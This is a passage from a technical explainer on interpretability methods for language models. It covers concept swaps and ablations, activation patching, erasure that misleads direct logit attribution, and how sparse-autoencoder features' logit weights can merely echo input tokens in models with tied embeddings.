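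A weak effect is harder to interpret than a strong one, for two reasons. First, zero may not be a neutral value. If states normally contain some amount of a direction, replacing it with the average amount changes them less than removing it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats these as different doses of the same intervention and notes that the choice between them can change which components look important. Second, later layers can compensate for what is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed the output of individual attention layers and found that a later attention layer sometimes increased its effect on the output, partly replacing what was lost.

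### Swapping two tokens' coordinates

Instead of removing a concept, one can exchange it for another and check whether the answer changes to match. If v_s is the direction of the original token and v_t that of its replacement, the swap is

V = [v_s v_t]

c = V⁺x

x′ = x + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amounts c of the two directions that together best approximate the state, accounting for any overlap between the directions. The function σ swaps these amounts, and the rest of the state stays the same. In the toy model, the state (3, 1) has c = (3, 1) for "the" and "Paris", so σ(c) = (1, 3) and the new state is (1, 3). Multiplying the change by a factor α > 1 makes the swap stronger.

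1. Choose a prompt with a known intermediate concept, and a replacement from the same category that would lead to a different answer.
2. Compute both tokens' directions for each layer in the band to be changed.
3. Run the model and make the swap at every position in those layers.
4. Check whether the top token is now the answer that the replacement implies.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. General damage to the model could easily stop it from answering 8, but would be unlikely to make it answer 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, the swap made the implied answer the top prediction in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

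Swapping out the "spider" direction might change the answer only because that direction already contains some "8". As a control, the researchers also swapped the answers' directions and varied the layers where they made each swap. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17 percent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out the number.

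The researchers also built a direction for each intermediate concept without a lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that implied the concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. They then split each direction into a combination of a few Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it produced the implied answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, so most of its effect evidently came from later layers converting it into a form the lens can read.

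Swaps fail often enough that one failure is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use what the lens shows. In another test, the researchers applied the same swap to different questions about a country, month, animal or number. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for numbers. Swaps mostly failed when the original token's direction was weak in the state before the swap. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the directions it uses for them may not match those of the number tokens.

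*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated these experiments on open models. On a Qwen model, swaps succeeded in 42 percent of the 192 trials, close to Anthropic's 40 percent, and in 52 percent of trials with two-step prompts. On two models that repeatedly run the same layers, swaps succeeded in only 29 and 6 percent of trials with two-step prompts. The basic result holds outside Anthropic's models, but not for every architecture.

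### Do Jacobian-lens directions matter more?

Gurnee and colleagues used both interventions to compare the three lenses. They ablated each lens's direction for the intermediate concept and measured the KL divergence from the original output. On the multi-step prompts, ablating Jacobian-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as ablating logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. Swaps along Jacobian-lens directions also flipped the answer substantially more often on all three Claude models.

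Part of this advantage is expected, since the Jacobian lens, unlike the other two, is built from effects on the final layer. The comparison still isn't circular, because the lens averages those effects over unrelated texts, which doesn't guarantee that the direction for "spider" will control a question about legs. A larger divergence could simply mean more damage, so the swaps are stronger evidence. The paper's text describes the ablation as applied only at the position of the reading, but the caption to the results gives all positions, so it would be worth testing both when repeating the experiment.

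*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, the Minerva study, is less favorable to intervening with the Jacobian lens, and suggests that the lens is mainly useful for reading states rather than changing them. The study used 25 prompts and one 7-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't refute the lens's advantage for interventions, but it is a reason to test that advantage on each new model.

Neither result is very informative about early layers. When Anthropic's paper specifies which layers were changed, the changes mostly begin 38 percent of the way up the model, at about the depth where the Jacobian lens starts to return sensible words.

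### Patching a state from another prompt

Activation patching replaces a whole state, so it doesn't depend on any lens having found the right direction. It needs three runs:

1. Run a source prompt, such as one about the location of the Eiffel Tower, and save its states.
2. Run a target prompt that differs as little as possible, such as one about the Colosseum, and record its output.
3. Run the target prompt again, replace the state at one layer and position with the corresponding state from the source, and let the remaining layers run.

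In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the source state is the layer-20 state at "Tower", whose top-ranked token is "France". Patching this state into the Colosseum prompt changes the model's output from "Rome" to "Paris". The state is therefore enough to change the answer, but the new answer is not the state's top-ranked token.

To compare many patches, researchers often express the result as a fraction. Let Δ be the logit of the source's answer minus the average logit of its main competitors. The fraction restored is then

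R = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, 1 means the model now favors the source prompt's answer as strongly on the target prompt as it did on the source prompt, and a negative value means the patch made that answer less likely.

The main control is a patch from a prompt that differs in wording but has the same answer as the target. If this patch also changes the output, it is disturbing the model rather than transferring the answer. It also helps to try other layers and positions, as Gupta and colleagues did to find where the set of possible answers becomes fixed. Even a well-controlled patch copies the whole state, so it can't show that the model used the particular token a lens ranked first.

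A narrower version transfers only the difference between two average states. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states over many prompts whose first intermediate result was 21, did the same for prompts with a different value, and added the difference to the state at a single layer. Changing the 21 flipped the answer only at around 71 percent of the depth, changing the 42 worked at around 79 percent, and changing the 49 worked only in the last few layers. Each number also reached the top of the Jacobian lens's readings at the same depth, so here the lens located the computation correctly.

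### When later layers erase an early contribution

Direct logit attribution scores a component's output as if it stayed in the residual stream to the end. Suppose an early block in the toy model adds (0, +2), a later block removes it by adding (0, −2), and the final state is (3, 1). The method gives the early block a score of +0.89 for "Paris" and the later block −0.89. These scores correctly sum to zero, but someone who looks only at the early block would conclude that it helps the model predict "Paris", even though the later block removed its contribution.

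Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a real case in GELU-4L, a four-layer research model. To track a component's output b through the network, they measured how much of it was present in a later state a:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

A value of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means none of it is. For one attention head in the first layer, the value stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then dropped almost to 0 after attention in the third. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91 percent of the first-layer head's output.

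The later heads could have been writing in that direction regardless of the first head's output. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from what the six heads moved between positions, but left it in the residual stream. After the third layer's attention, 91 percent of the first head's output remained, compared with 12 percent normally, so the later heads were mostly responding to what the first head had written.

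The researchers then looked for prompts on which direct logit attribution would be misleading. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom", and the method gives the first-layer head a high score for favoring "bottom" over "top". But the score stayed the same when the researchers replaced the head's input with each of 300 random texts. The head's output happens to resemble "bottom" regardless of the prompt. For four other heads with high scores, the same replacement changed the scores sharply, as expected if a head is using the prompt.

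A logit-lens reading taken between the first head and the erasing heads would presumably also give "bottom" too high a score on any text. The study covers one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. It recommends testing prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant contribution no longer looks helpful, and adding activation patching to capture indirect effects.

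### An answer encoded early and suppressed late

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* applies a similar idea to whole answers. It tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on counting how often a letter occurs in a word, with correct answers of 1, 2 or 3. Their accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, almost always answered 1. Yet probes trained on the state at the word's last token recovered the right count for held-out words more than 80 percent of the time at most layers, including early ones.

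The logit lens results suggested that the errors came from the last layers. The researchers tracked how much more probability the model gave its wrong answer than the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward layer of the second-to-last block widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, and the attention and feed-forward layers of the last block added another 9 and 8 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward layer added about 7.5 points, almost all of the effect. The paper concludes that the models compute the right answer and then suppress it.

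The evidence for that conclusion leaves a gap between the early encoding and the late suppression. Evidence for the encoding comes from trained probes, mostly at the word itself, while evidence for the suppression comes from the logit lens at the end of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, so some of the information may never have reached that position in usable form. The lens results also cover only prompts that the models got wrong. On those prompts, the wrong answer must end up more probable than the right one. Since early probabilities are usually near zero for every answer, that difference has to appear at some later layer, whether or not the right answer was ever more probable. Patching gave only modest support. One attention head in Qwen's last layer had a restored fraction of about −10 to −15 percent, but no head consistently carried the count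 to the end of the prompt.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) used a better control for a related claim. The correct answer was still readable with the logit lens for 23 to 42 percent of the questions that models answered wrongly, depending on the model. A trained probe found it for 27 to 31 percent, while a probe trained the same way on random labels flagged only 10 to 15 percent. This suggests that a model's states sometimes contain the right answer even when its output is wrong. But the logit lens and the tuned lens often disagreed about which questions these were, and both flagged only 36 to 59 percent of the questions that at least one of them flagged.

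### Readings that survive a check

Interventions often confirm what a lens shows. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model usually gives higher probability to endings above 32. The logit lens showed that certain attention heads promote the start year, and that feed-forward layers 9 and 10, near the end of the 12-layer model, promote the years after it.

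Hanna and colleagues multiplied each component's output by the unembedding matrix without the final normalization, and they worried that this might make the scores misleading. They checked the scores with *path patching*, which changes a component's input but lets the change reach the output only along a chosen path. They replaced the start year with one ending in 01 and sent the resulting change in individual layer 10 neurons to the logits, bypassing layer 11. The changes in the logits had the same pattern as the lens scores and differed only in magnitude, both for single neurons and for the ten most important ones together. They report that their other logit-lens results can be reproduced in the same way.

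This answers the worry about normalization, but it can't detect erasure, because a direct path skips the later layers just as the lens does. That matters less in layer 10, with only one layer above it, than it would in layer 2. The same paper shows that the problem grows quickly in earlier layers. The lens had shown no greater-than pattern in feed-forward layer 8, but when the researchers patched that layer, cutting off its direct effect lowered the model's performance by 14 percent, and cutting off its effect through later layers lowered it by 39 percent.

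A further test included indirect effects. The researchers gave the altered year to the whole model except along the paths they believed produced the answer. The model kept about 90 percent of its original performance, so the components they had identified were nearly sufficient for the task. The states entering the feed-forward layers were neatly ordered by start year, but removing the dimensions that showed this order made little difference to the model's answers.

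## Finding the output tokens that a sparse feature promotes

Multiplying a sparse feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix gives the feature's logit weights, which show the tokens it directly promotes. This calculation requires no input text or forward pass, so it takes little enough compute to run for every feature in a dictionary. In early layers, though, the token with the largest weight is often the one the model has just processed, which is easy to mistake for a prediction.

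### From a decoder direction to a ranked list

1. Take the feature's decoder direction d, a row of W_dec, and scale it to length one.
2. Multiply each entry by the final normalization's learned weight. Skip this step if the software has already merged these weights into W_U.
3. Multiply the result by W_U to get one logit weight per token.
4. Subtract the average weight over the vocabulary from every weight.
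5. Sort the tokens and list, say, the ten highest and the ten lowest.

In one line:

w = (γ ⊙ d)W_U

Step 4 centers the weights to make their signs easier to interpret. After centering, a positive weight means that the feature raises a token's logit more than it raises the average token's. Centering doesn't change the ranking or the probabilities after softmax.

Suppose a feature in the toy model has the decoder direction (−0.6, 0.8) and is active with a strength of 2. It adds (−1.2, 1.6) to the state, changing it from (3, 1) to (1.8, 2.6).

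| | "the" | "river" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit weight | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Centered logit weight | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Probability before | 49% | 31% | 20% |
| Probability after | 28% | 33% | 39% |

The top token changes from "the" to "Paris". RMSNorm divides both states by √5, so the logit of "Paris" rises by 2 × 1.4/√5, or about 1.25, relative to that of "the". This multiplies the odds of "Paris" over "the" by e^1.25, or about 3.5.

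"River" becomes slightly more likely even though its centered weight is zero. For a small push, the change in a token's probability is proportional to

p_i(w_i − Σ_j p_j w_j)

so a token gains if its weight is above the average weighted by the current probabilities. At (3, 1) that average is −0.10, because "the" has almost half the probability and a negative weight. At (1, 3) it is 0.30, and the same feature would make "river" less likely. The two ends of a feature's list are therefore more reliable than the middle.

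If the divisor in RMSNorm stayed the same, a feature's effect on the odds would grow exponentially with its strength, so doubling the strength from 2 to 4 would square the factor of 3.5 to about 12. In the toy model, the state also gets longer, which increases the divisor, so the actual factor is about 8. For a feature in an early layer, the divisor is the size of the final state, as in direct logit attribution. Logit weights don't include this divisor or the feature's strength on a given text, so they rank the tokens but don't give the size of the effect.

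Studies differ in how they normalize decoder directions. The formula in Bloom and Lin (2024), *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, has no normalization step, whereas Liu and Deng apply the whole final normalization to each direction. As with whole states, the division in RMSNorm does not change the token ranking. It is better to leave out LayerNorm's learned bias. The model adds this bias once to every state, whichever features are active, so applying it to each direction would add the same token scores to every feature's list.

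Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, displays the results for many public autoencoders. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), each feature's page shows the tokens with the highest and lowest weights, texts that strongly activate the feature, and a histogram of all the weights.

### Sorting features by the shape of their weights

The histogram can be more informative than the top ten tokens. Bloom and Lin summarized it with three standard statistics. The standard deviation σ measures how widely the weights spread around their mean μ, and the other two are

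skewness = average of ((w_i − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((w_i − μ)/σ)⁴

Skewness is positive when the longer tail is on the side of promoted tokens. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few tokens lie far from the rest. It would be 1, the lowest possible, for a feature that raised half the vocabulary by one unit and lowered the other half by one unit, and about 50,000 for a feature that raised only one token out of 50,000.

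For most of the features, the weights had a roughly bell-shaped distribution with some outliers. The promoted outliers were often related words, while the suppressed ones often made no sense. Bloom and Lin also described four less typical kinds of features, partly modeled on types of neurons that earlier work had found in GPT-2.

| Type | Shape of the weights | What the feature does |
|---|---|---|
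| Local context | Low standard deviation, high kurtosis | Promotes one token or a small set, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Partition | High standard deviation, right skew, low kurtosis, often two humps | Separates tokens by whether they start with a space or a capital letter |
| Prediction | High skewness, standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07 | Promotes a larger class, such as digits or verbs of one form |
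| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Lowers a class of tokens |

These types have no exact boundaries, and Bloom and Lin did not count the features in each. They were unsure whether suppression features differ from partition features. The range for the standard deviation depends on the scale of the model's unembedding matrix, so it probably won't transfer to other models.

More importantly for early layers, Bloom and Lin note that they explored only layer 8 of the 12-layer GPT-2 small in detail, although their post plots skewness and kurtosis for every layer. Features with high skewness promote sensible classes of words at layer 8, but this doesn't establish that a layer-1 feature with high skewness is a prediction feature.

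The same post adapts a test from genetics to check whether a feature promotes a whole set of tokens. The test goes down the ranked list and keeps a running total, which rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it. If the total climbs high early on, the set is concentrated near the top. The ten highest tokens of one feature suggested that it promotes pairs of capital letters after a space, but the test indicated that it promotes tokens in capital letters generally. GPT-2's vocabulary has 2,775 such tokens.

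The test can only find sets that someone thought to include, and overlap between sets can make its results misleading. One feature scored much higher for boys' names than for girls' names, but its most promoted tokens included titles such as "Mr", not the common boys' names in the set. The feature also often fired on punctuation after "he" or "his". Bloom and Lin did not compute significance levels, which would matter when testing thousands of features against many sets.

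Later researchers have used similar statistics for other purposes. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses the overall size of a feature's logit weights, their entropy, and the share of the total absolute weight that falls on the top k tokens. The paper does not compare absolute weights between model families because Gemma-2 limits the size of its final logits.

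### How well the tokens describe a feature

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting texts that activate it strongly and having a language model summarize what they share. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this with two methods based on the feature's effect on the output. The first gives a language model the 50 tokens with the highest logit weights and the 50 with the lowest. The second strengthens the feature on 32 random text snippets and uses the tokens whose logits change most, so it includes the feature's indirect effects.

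The researchers scored the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers strengthened the feature and had the model generate text. A judge model was then given the description and had to pick out this text from among texts generated with two other features, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

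For residual-stream features of Gemma-2 2B, descriptions from logit weights passed the output test 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent for descriptions from activating texts. The latter generally did better on the input test, and combinations of the methods did best overall. For residual-stream features of GPT-2 small, however, logit weights had no advantage on the output test, with a pass rate of 42.8 percent compared with 44.1 percent for activating texts. The output scores of the logit-weight descriptions were also lower in early layers and improved gradually with depth.

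The two kinds of description can differ even when both are right. The researchers compared them for 100 Gemma-2 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For 23 others, the tokens suggested a broader version of the concept in the texts, and for the last 23 the two descriptions complemented each other. One feature in the paper fires on text about business and competition but promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", so its logit weights alone would suggest a feature about armed conflict.

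Features for single languages also show that an early feature can respond to quite specific inputs without its logit weights reflecting this. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) identified 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B that fire mostly on text in one language. The deeper ones increasingly promoted tokens from that language, but the shallower ones tended to promote generic tokens, often English or a mixture of languages.

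### Matching features to input and output tokens

Liu and Deng compared the tokens that activate a feature with those it promotes, in every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. If e is a feature's encoder direction and d its decoder direction, the two sets of scores are

input scores = eW_Eᵀ

output scores = Norm(d)W_U

A token has a high input score if its embedding points along the direction that activates the feature. Its output score is its logit weight before centering.

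They then needed a rule for deciding whether the top tokens belong together. From 23 candidate measures they chose three that overlap only moderately:

- *Spelling similarity* is high when the top ten tokens are variants of one word. For each pair, it is one minus the number of single-character edits needed to turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer token. "Cold" and "colder" differ by two edits, so their similarity is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67.
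- *Embedding similarity* is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the top ten tokens. It is high when the model represents the tokens in similar ways.
- *Top-100 entropy* is low when a few tokens score far above the others. It applies softmax to the 100 highest scores and computes their entropy with natural logarithms, so its maximum is ln 100, or 4.605.

A feature counts as *semantic* only if it meets all three thresholds. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of one representative layer and used the same values for all other layers.

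| Scores | Model | Layer used | Minimum spelling similarity | Minimum embedding similarity | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.612 |
| Output | Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.550 |
| Output | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.911 |
| Input | Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.149 | 0.282 | 4.6048 |
| Input | Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 0.153 | 0.348 | 4.6050 |
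| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.144 | 0.028 | 4.5976 |

Some entropy limits are much stricter than others. An entropy of 0.61 corresponds to scores spread evenly over about 1.8 tokens, and one of 2.91 to about 18 tokens. The limits for input scores correspond to an even spread over more than 99 of the 100 tokens, so a feature can pass with an almost flat distribution. These limits are probably so loose because the formula for input scores has no normalization, and softmax is nearly flat when all scores are small. Pass rates for input and output scores therefore aren't directly comparable.

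With these thresholds, the share of features whose output scores passed, on average across layers, was 24 percent in Gemma-2-2B, 26 percent in Gemma-2-9B and 21 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages depend heavily on the choice of the median. For Gemma-2-9B, loosening all three thresholds to the 25th percentile raised the rate to about 50 percent, and tightening them to the 75th lowered it to 10 percent. But the ranking of layers by pass rate was more stable. For output scores, it stayed almost the same throughout this range, with a correlation of at least 0.95. For input scores, the correlation fell as low as 0.72.

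That pattern differs sharply between the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has untied embeddings, almost no features in the early layers had coherent output tokens, but the share rose steadily to over 50 percent at the last layer. The share with coherent input tokens was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the layers. In both Gemma-2 models, which have tied embeddings, the share with coherent output tokens was high in the first layers, fell toward the middle and rose again near the end. The input scores followed much the same curve.

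To check the rule, Liu and Deng showed the top five tokens of each sampled feature to Llama-3-70B-Instruct and asked whether they expressed one coherent meaning. They sampled eight layers for each model and type of score, with 1,000 features per layer that met all three criteria and 1,000 that met none. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

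For the output scores of Gemma-2-2B, the judge agreed with the rule 91 percent of the time. Half of the features had passed, so chance agreement is 50 percent and κ is about 0.82. Over all models and both types of score, κ averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.80 to 0.87.

This is good evidence that the rule picks out coherent lists, but the sample left out features that met only one or two criteria, which are the hardest to classify. The judge also saw only the tokens, so its agreement doesn't show that a feature affects the output. A feature without a coherent list may still be useful, for example by steering attention in later layers.

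### When the list repeats the input

Tied embeddings offer a simpler explanation for the Gemma-2 results than the idea that many early features already predict particular words. They also bias the logit lens toward the input token in the lowest layers. An autoencoder in those layers reconstructs a state that is still largely the current token's embedding, so a feature that detects a token will tend to have a decoder direction close to that token's embedding. The feature's list of promoted tokens will then start with the detected token, followed by similar ones.

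Suppose the toy model has tied embeddings, so that "the" enters as (1, 0). A low-layer feature that detects "the" would have a decoder direction near (1, 0), with logit weights of 1 for "the", 0.5 for "river" and 0 for "Paris". The feature only represents that the current token is "the", but these weights suggest that it predicts "the" as the next token.

If the embeddings were untied and "the" had the input embedding (0.6, 0.8), the same feature would have weights of 0.8 for "Paris", 0.7 for "river" and 0.6 for "the". This order would be arbitrary because the input and output embedding matrices would be unrelated. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the resulting list would usually be incoherent, as in Llama's early layers.

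Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this echo in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using 100 random features from each layer. They listed the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights for each feature and computed two scores. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. For the *output score*, they greatly strengthened the feature on the prompt "In my experience," and measured the probability of the best-ranked token on the list, adjusted for its rank.

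In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way around, and in between both scores were low. At layer 8 of the 2B model, for example, the top five tokens of one feature are all forms of "primary". The feature fires on that word and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues made it very strong, the model mostly repeated "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A layer-22 feature whose top tokens are forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it moderately produced fluent sentences about hair.

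Arad and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens is often uninterpretable in early layers, but reply that many features have coherent token lists even in layers 0 and 1. In a model with tied embeddings, however, a feature could also have a coherent list because the list repeats the feature's input tokens. Coherent lists therefore show that multiplying by the unembedding matrix recovers something about the feature, but this may be its input rather than the tokens it promotes.

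The encoder direction helps to tell the two apart:

1. Check whether the model ties its embeddings.
2. Multiply the feature's encoder direction by the transposed embedding matrix and list the top tokens.
3. Compare this list with the tokens that have the highest logit weights.
4. If the lists overlap, look at which tokens actually activate the feature in real text.
5. Strengthen the feature on a neutral prompt and see whether the listed tokens become likely.

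| Tokens that activate the feature | Top tokens by logit weight | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "primary" | "primary", "Primary" | Echo of the input |
| "primary" | "school", "election" | Prediction from the current token |
| Many different tokens | "hair", "hairs" | Prediction from context |

Step 4 is necessary because the encoder list alone can mislead in a tied model. In Gemma-2-9B, Liu and Deng found an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The two lists will therefore often overlap in late layers too. A late feature that promotes "hair" may have "hair" at the top of its encoder list because the state already partly predicts that word, even if the word isn't in the text. This may be why Gemma's input scores also rose toward the last layers, where few features probably detect input tokens.

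Gur-Arieh and colleagues also considered using the embedding matrix, but dropped it because it gave slightly worse descriptions. In their larger comparison, descriptions of Gemma-2 features passed the input test 41 percent of the time with the unembedding matrix and 37 percent with the embedding matrix. Gemma-2 is a tied model, so the two matrices contain the same numbers, and the gap must come from noise or from something else in the procedure. The test also averaged over all layers, whereas Llama's input tokens are coherent mainly in the first third.

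### What changes when a feature is removed

Liu and Deng tested whether features with coherent output tokens affect those tokens. They sampled up to 100 such features in each of eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they took the text from Neuronpedia that activates the feature most strongly and cut the text off at the token where the activation peaks. They then set the activation to zero, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the logit of the feature's top token changed.

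The researchers matched each feature with a control feature from the same layer that failed all three criteria, had a decoder direction of nearly the same length and was active at the same position. They removed the control in the same way and measured the change for the same token.

| Model and layer | Median change, semantic feature | Median change, control | Pairs in which the semantic feature had the larger effect |
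|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 10 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers, the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. The logit weights therefore identify tokens the feature can influence, even when many later layers could have changed or canceled its contribution.

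However, the control is weaker than it looks, because ablation removes the decoder direction multiplied by the activation, and the two features were matched only on the direction's length. The researchers chose each text to activate the semantic feature as strongly as possible, so the control was probably much less active on it. Part of the gap may arise because ablating the semantic feature changes the state more. Scaling the control so that both ablations remove equally large vectors would settle this.

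Testing each feature only on its strongest text also doesn't show what the feature does at weaker activations, which are the majority. The effect on the odds shrinks exponentially as the activation weakens, and weak activations may not represent the same thing as strong ones. In a July 2024 post on labeling features automatically, the research group EleutherAI noted that weak activations tend to be less related to a feature's apparent meaning. Using one text per feature can't show whether the effect depends on the context either. A more informative test would sample texts from the whole range of activations and compare the measured change with the change that the logit weights predict.

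The results for layers 5 and 10 of Gemma-2-9B don't rule out an echo. Liu and Deng report the absolute size of the change, so the table doesn't show whether removing the feature made the token more or less likely. Even a drop in the token's likelihood would be compatible with an echo, because a copy of the input token's embedding in the state also raises that token's logit somewhat.

This also explains how the effects can be so clear even though Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero in the same model's early layers. A logit change of 1.36 multiplies a token's odds by about 3.9. A token with a probability of one in a million would rise to only about four in a million, which is far too little to show up in a score based on probability.

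For Llama, the ablations began at layer 16, halfway through the model, because hardly any early features had coherent output tokens to test. Liu and Deng point out that ablation can't test what activates a feature, because it removes only what the feature writes. The evidence that Llama's early features detect particular tokens therefore comes from the weights and the judge.

### Early features that respond to a single token

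Experiments on GPT-2 give more direct evidence that many early features fire on a particular token whatever surrounds it. EleutherAI looked for features whose strong activations involved at most 20 different tokens, then placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones and checked whether the feature still fired. In a sample of 1,000 features from GPT-2's odd-numbered layers, a substantial share of the early ones did.

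*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studied features that fire on one vocabulary item and its variants, such as different forms of the same word. In GPT-2 small, 91 percent of these features were in layer 0, which does not mean that 91 percent of layer-0 features respond to one token. The single-token features were also more closely aligned with the token embeddings than features with several meanings. GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, so the logit weights of single-token features are especially likely to favor the tokens they fire on.

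The autoencoder itself may produce some of these features. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the features in a widely used set of GPT-2 small autoencoders mainly reconstruct common single tokens. Some tokens are far more common than others in the training text, and the state at a position usually resembles the state that its token would produce alone. An autoencoder can therefore reduce its error a lot by dedicating features to common tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm found that single tokens activate features mostly in early layers, while pairs of tokens activate them more often in later layers. But even at layer 8, 76 percent of the features fired on at least one token presented alone.

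Dooms and Wilhelm then gave the autoencoder a lookup table with one learned vector per token, and added the current token's vector to the reconstruction. The features no longer had to represent the token itself, and fewer than 5 percent of those in the new autoencoders were single-token features, even though the reconstructed states came from the same model. The number of single-token features thus depends on the autoencoder's design as well as on the layer. It also depends on the autoencoder's size, since features in larger dictionaries each responded to fewer tokens.

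In Gemma-2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that a feature's output list can help find text that activates it. They took 1,850 features, spread evenly over the layers, for which Neuronpedia had no activating text. They tried up to 1,600 prompts on each, some written by a language model from the feature's description and others assembled from the tokens it promotes and suppresses. The prompts activated 62 percent of the residual-stream features and 9 percent of those from feed-forward layers. For 73 percent of the activated features, a prompt containing only the beginning-of-text marker and one token from the list was enough. Some of these successes may be due to chance, since they tried so many prompts on each feature, but overlap between input and output tokens is expected in a model with tied embeddings.

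Simple features also occur in deep layers. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses an autoencoder that can select a different layer for each token. Features for families of related words came mostly from shallow layers, though about 35 percent came from deep ones. In a category that combined token-level patterns, syntax and noise, 25.5 percent came from shallow layers and 40.1 percent from deep ones. A feature's depth therefore gives some reason to suspect an echo, but the tokens that activate it are much better evidence.

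## Following an early feature through the later layers

Logit weights are least informative for early features because they leave out how the later layers respond to what a feature adds to the residual stream. Those responses can outweigh the feature's direct effect on the logits and favor different tokens.

### The two parts of a feature's effect

Suppose a feature with decoder direction d becomes slightly more active. The state moves along d, and the next block (attention or a feed-forward layer) changes its output in response. For a small change that response is J₁d, where J₁ is the block's Jacobian. Since the block adds its output to the stream, the state has now changed by d + J₁d, or (I + J₁)d, where I is the identity matrix. With vectors as columns and two blocks left before the output, the effect on the logits is

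W_Uᵀ(I + J₂)(I + J₁)d = W_Uᵀd + W_Uᵀ(J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁)d

apart from the final normalization. The term W_Uᵀd is the direct effect, which is the same as the feature's logit weights. The rest is the indirect effect. It includes each block's response to the feature and, in J₂J₁d, the second block's response to the first block's response.

With m blocks, the product expands into 2^m terms. In the 12-layer GPT-2 small, a feature at the end of the first layer has 22 blocks above it, which gives about 4.2 million terms, and only one is the direct effect. A feature at the end of the eleventh layer has two blocks above it, which gives four terms. The direct projection therefore leaves out far more terms for an early feature, though the count doesn't measure how large those terms are.

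In the toy model, one feature has decoder direction (1, 0), and the last layer swaps the two coordinates by adding (x₂ − x₁, x₁ − x₂). The layer's response to the feature is (−1, 1).

| | "the" | "river" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Indirect effect | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total effect | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The logit weights put "the" first, but the feature actually promotes "Paris".

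### Detecting input and driving output

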